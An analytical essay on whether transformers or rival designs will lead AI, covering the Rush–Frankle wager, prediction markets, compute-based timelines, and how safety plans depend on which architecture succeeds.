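A bet will soon settle a smaller question, whether another design will overtake transformers. In 2022 Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, that one would. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

Rush explained his side to Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford, in an interview that Potts published with a transcript (Potts 2022, *Podcast episode*). Rush said he had been preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and had concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing essential had and that code from 2017 would still look familiar. He hoped that an outsider with a small budget could do better, and his candidate was S4, a state space model. A transformer compares each word with every earlier one, which takes about half a million comparisons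 for 1,000 words and 50 million for 10,000. A state space model carries forward a running summary of fixed size, so ten times as many words take only ten times as much work.

Rush already expected to lose the wager, which he called a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing. Training a very large model means collecting computers and building software years in advance, so he thought developers wouldn't risk a new design even if a better one existed. He also feared that chip makers would build transformers into their hardware, making them even more dominant and alternatives even harder to explore.

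His idea has fared better than his side of the bet. Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, recalls that Mamba and Striped Hyena, two designs without full attention, caused great excitement in December 2023 but then faded, partly because they were awkward to implement and train. By early 2026 their descendants were appearing in a series of releases, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4. These models are hybrids in a different sense from the one used so far, because they mix attention layers with recurrent ones inside a single neural network. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, found that a purely recurrent model falls behind when it has to repeat something from earlier in the text, because it has no attention to look back with. Ai2's hybrid avoided that weakness and seemed to do better than the plain transformer on content words, such as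 nouns and verbs.

### Why the markets disagree

Prediction markets have given different odds on transformers. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market that copies the wager, gave Frankle a 64 per cent chance of winning, up from 56 per cent. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a nearly identical question, gave 98 per cent. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the Metaculus figure had climbed from 72 per cent. The 98 per cent figure also came from only 19 people.

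The bigger problem is whether a hybrid counts as a transformer. A forecaster might give a 60 per cent chance that the leading model will be an ordinary transformer, 37 per cent that it will be a hybrid and 3 per cent that it will be something else. This forecaster should bet at 97 per cent if hybrids count and at 60 per cent if they don't. If the rules don't cover hybrids and either decision is equally likely, 78 or 79 per cent is about right. The same beliefs can thus produce odds almost as far apart as the real ones. Traders on the Manifold market asked about hybrids, and the text of the wager doesn't settle the question. One trader did ask Rush about mixtures of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each word, and reported that they count as transformers if the experts do.

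Other markets have written rules, and the rules differ:

- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* reached 97 per cent. It counted anything still recognisable as a transformer and promised to resolve close calls in the transformer's favour.
- Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* gave 15 per cent, and hybrids that include transformer parts don't count as a loss of dominance.
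- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* gave 44 per cent. A hybrid qualifies only if attention does more than half the work of combining information from different words.
- Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* gave 46 per cent to a new and significantly better design, and a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components counts as new.

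Some of these markets had only a handful of traders, so their exact prices mean little. The pattern still makes sense, since transformers have the highest odds where the rules count hybrids as transformers. The market about the first AGI also covers a much longer period than the others, which leaves more time for a successor to transformers to emerge.

Counting layers doesn't always help either, because some layers are both attention and recurrence. In linear attention, each word has a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$, which are single numbers in this example and long lists in practice. Suppose three words have keys 1, 2 and 3 and values 4, 5 and 6, and the third word's query is 2. The attention method multiplies the query by each key and its value, then adds the results: 2×1×4 + 2×2×5 + 2×3×6 = 64. The recurrent method keeps a running total of key times value, which goes from 4 to 14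 to 32, then multiplies it by the query: 2 × 32 = 64. The two methods always give the same answer, so the layer can be described as either comparing words or carrying a memory forward. Ordinary attention also passes each comparison through an exponential function before adding, so this running total no longer works.

Every serious contender is a neural network that learns by gradient descent, so whichever wins, the result will provide very little evidence about neural networks in general. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman betting that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. That architecture would presumably also be a neural network that learns by gradient descent.

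The episode does show that replacing even one part of a neural network is hard when conditions are favourable, and a rival without neural networks would have to replace far more. The new layers run on the same chips, learn from the same data and use the same training method, yet they took more than two years to spread, and they were added to transformers instead of displacing them.

### Forecasts from computing power

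Many forecasts of human-level AI are based on estimates of how much computation it will need and when somebody will be able to afford it. These estimates are very informative about neural networks but provide very little information about other routes.

The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network that could transform the economy. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to mature, the brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations by adulthood. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about $10^{41}$. She placed several estimates for training a network of roughly the brain's size between these two figures. She weighed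 all the estimates and gave a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

Training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 20 times the estimate for a human brain growing to adulthood, and GPT-4 still didn't match an adult. This isn't very surprising, because artificial networks learn far less from each example than people do, and Cotra had given that anchor little weight. But it shows that the number of operations a brain uses is only a rough guide to how many an artificial neural network needs. It is hardly any guide to how many a symbolic reasoner or a system like AXIOM would need.

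More recent calculations rely less on biology. The trends that Shah and colleagues cite imply that physical computation grows fourfold a year, while better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Together, they multiply effective computation by about 11 each year. If a future system needs 10,000 times the effective computation of today's systems, physical growth alone would take 6.6 years to provide it, and physical growth combined with better algorithms would take 3.8 years. A discovery that cut the requirement a hundredfold would reduce the 3.8 years to 1.9.

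That eight-month figure comes from language models, so it doesn't measure how quickly a rival would improve. But steady algorithmic progress isn't unique to neural networks. Shah and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Katja Grace of six areas, including chess, Go and solving logical puzzles, in which better algorithms had contributed between 50 and 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Neural networks played almost no part in those gains.

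Instead of using computation, other forecasters extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, a measure developed by the testing organisation METR. These forecasts also depend on the route to AI, though this is easier to miss. All the systems in the trend are language models or close relatives, so it tracks progress within one family. A rival approach would have a separate trend, probably starting much lower, and nobody knows how fast it would rise.

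Leaving rivals out biases these forecasts towards later dates. The first human-level AI will arrive by whichever route is quickest, so an extra route can only bring the date forward, unless it takes resources from the others. If networks have a 50 per cent chance of getting there by some date and rivals independently have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55 per cent. An unexpected obstacle to progress in neural networks would push the date back, and for the next few years this is a bigger source of error than an unexpected rival.

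### What a rival would need

Deep learning's history gives a rough idea of how long a rival might need to overtake it. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Deep learning therefore took eight to ten years to go from a convincing win on one important task to systems that seemed intelligent across many. If a rival had a comparable win in 2027 and developed at the same speed, it would reach that stage between 2035 and 2037, several years after Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI.

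That is another reason a constant 2 per cent a year is too simple. No rival seems to have had a breakthrough comparable to neural networks' ImageNet result yet, so the chance that one overtakes them in the next five years is probably well below 10 per cent. If the annual chance were zero for five years and 2 per cent after that, the chance over 25 years would still be 33 per cent.

A rival could move faster than deep learning did because it would start with enormous data centres, good benchmarks and investors who have seen what a new approach can be worth. At twice deep learning's speed, a rival that won in 2027 would reach generality in 2031 or 2032. But Shah and colleagues point out that the investments target the current paradigm, and that a different one would struggle to use them as efficiently. A rival that suits GPUs could rent them by the hour, whereas one that needs Overmann's memory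 chips would first have to persuade somebody to manufacture them in large numbers.

To be convincing, a rival to neural networks would also have to improve reliably with more computation or data, so that investors could predict what a hundredfold increase would achieve. The best search programs for Go improved for years before a method that improved faster overtook them. Most importantly, the rival would have to work in many domains, whereas HAGeo beat the original AlphaGeometry but did not lead to progress outside geometry. It would have to handle language and images without a neural network. If it used one for those tasks, it would be a hybrid.

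Being better in the long run isn't enough to make a rival approach first, because the leader keeps improving too. Suppose that on some measure of ability a rival starts at about a thousandth of the leader's level, and the leader doubles every year. A rival that doubles every six months would take about ten years to catch up, and one that doubles every four months would take about five.

Developers of neural networks can also add rivals' good ideas to their own systems, as they did with search in AlphaGo, code interpreters in chatbots and recurrent layers in the new language models. I suspect most successful rivals will be absorbed in this way. Forecasters could then argue about whether the combined system was still mainly a neural network, as they do about the Rush–Frankle wager.

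These odds are less discouraging for people who work on alternatives than they sound. A 5 per cent chance of producing the first human-level AI would justify a lot of spending if these alternatives now get 1 per cent of the money, provided that extra money would improve their chances. An approach that never comes first might still be cheaper, easier to check or useful as part of something else. Forecasts could also be self-fulfilling. If everyone takes a 95 per cent forecast as a reason to fund only neural networks, the remaining 5 per cent will shrink whatever the merits of the alternatives.

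### When AI does the research

AI systems already do some AI research, and could come to do most of it. This might entrench neural networks, because an AI system doing research learns from a literature that is mostly about them, uses software written for them, and can test an improvement to a network within hours. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and keep the best, had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster and cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Gains of this kind are easy to measure and make neural networks cheaper, so any other approach has to do better to compete.

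Shah and colleagues expect something similar on a larger scale. They find it plausible that AI systems doing AI research will set off a feedback loop, but for the foreseeable future they expect these systems to do the same kinds of research that people do now. If so, the systems will inherit people's habits, including that of working on neural networks.

Automated research could also give neglected ideas their first proper test. If 1 per cent of researchers now work on alternatives to neural networks and automation multiplies all research effort by 100, the alternatives will get as much effort in a year as the whole field gets today. Researchers could then see what symbolic methods would achieve after another thousand careers of work. Computation would be the main constraint, which would favour methods that need little of it. An automated laboratory could try thousands of variations on Pluribus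 for the price of training one modest language model.

Faster research would also change any forecast made in calendar years. If the 2 per cent chance of a change of approach applies to each year of research at today's pace, and research speeds up tenfold, five calendar years would contain 50 years' worth of research, and the chance of a change in that time would rise from 10 to 64 per cent.

That doesn't make the next-system claim much less likely. An AI that could run a research programme well enough to invent a successor to neural networks would already be close to human level, and may have passed it. If that AI is a neural network, the next-system claim will have come true before the successor exists. The successor could still refute the necessity claim, and could matter far more than the AI that invented it.

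### Plans that depend on the route

Safety plans need a model of how developers will build dangerous AI, so uncertainty about the route makes the plans uncertain too. Shah and colleagues expect their approach to "fail relatively gracefully" if progress stops, because AI that stops improving needs fewer safeguards. But if a new paradigm takes over, they say many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they will have to rethink the whole approach.

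Some parts would carry over better than others. Testing whether a system can help someone attack a power grid doesn't require knowing how it works, and neither does limiting which files and networks it can reach. Amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, aims to produce an accurate training signal. It would still be useful for any system that learns from feedback, but not for a handwritten program, which isn't trained. Interpretability, the attempt to read what a network is computing from its internal numbers, is the least likely to carry over. Tools made for transformers might be useless on a different design, although a symbolic system, whose rules people can already read, might not need them.

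The plan also covers less than the paradigm it assumes. Shah and colleagues define the paradigm by learning and search, but say they focus on foundation models that get their abilities through gradient descent. A system that learned without gradient descent could fit the paradigm and still make some of the safeguards obsolete.

A much smaller change could also cause trouble. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk of goal drift, in which a system's goals change because it has reasoned for so long and revised its picture of the world so much. One of their reasons is that current designs trade some ability to reason through many steps in sequence for fast parallel training, so they may not get far enough without "significant architectural innovation". The recurrent layers now spreading through language models are a modest step in that direction. They don't show that goal drift is close, but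 a better recurrent design could bring it closer without anyone thinking that the paradigm, or even the transformer, had been replaced.

The resources an approach requires matter as well as its design. DeepMind's measures against misuse rely on dangerous abilities appearing first in frontier models from a few central developers, who can then control access. Laws that use computation as a warning sign rely on a similar assumption. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A rival system that reached the same abilities on a few ordinary servers would fall below any such threshold, and blocking access to it would achieve little if other people could cheaply build their own.

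How much to prepare for this depends on the earlier arithmetic. Someone who expects human-level AI within five years can reasonably focus most safety work on today's networks, but a forecast of 25 years, with at least a 33 per cent chance for rival approaches, is a strong reason to support safety work that would apply whichever approach succeeds. Shah and colleagues recommend some slower research of this sort, including formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a program will do, and agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose.
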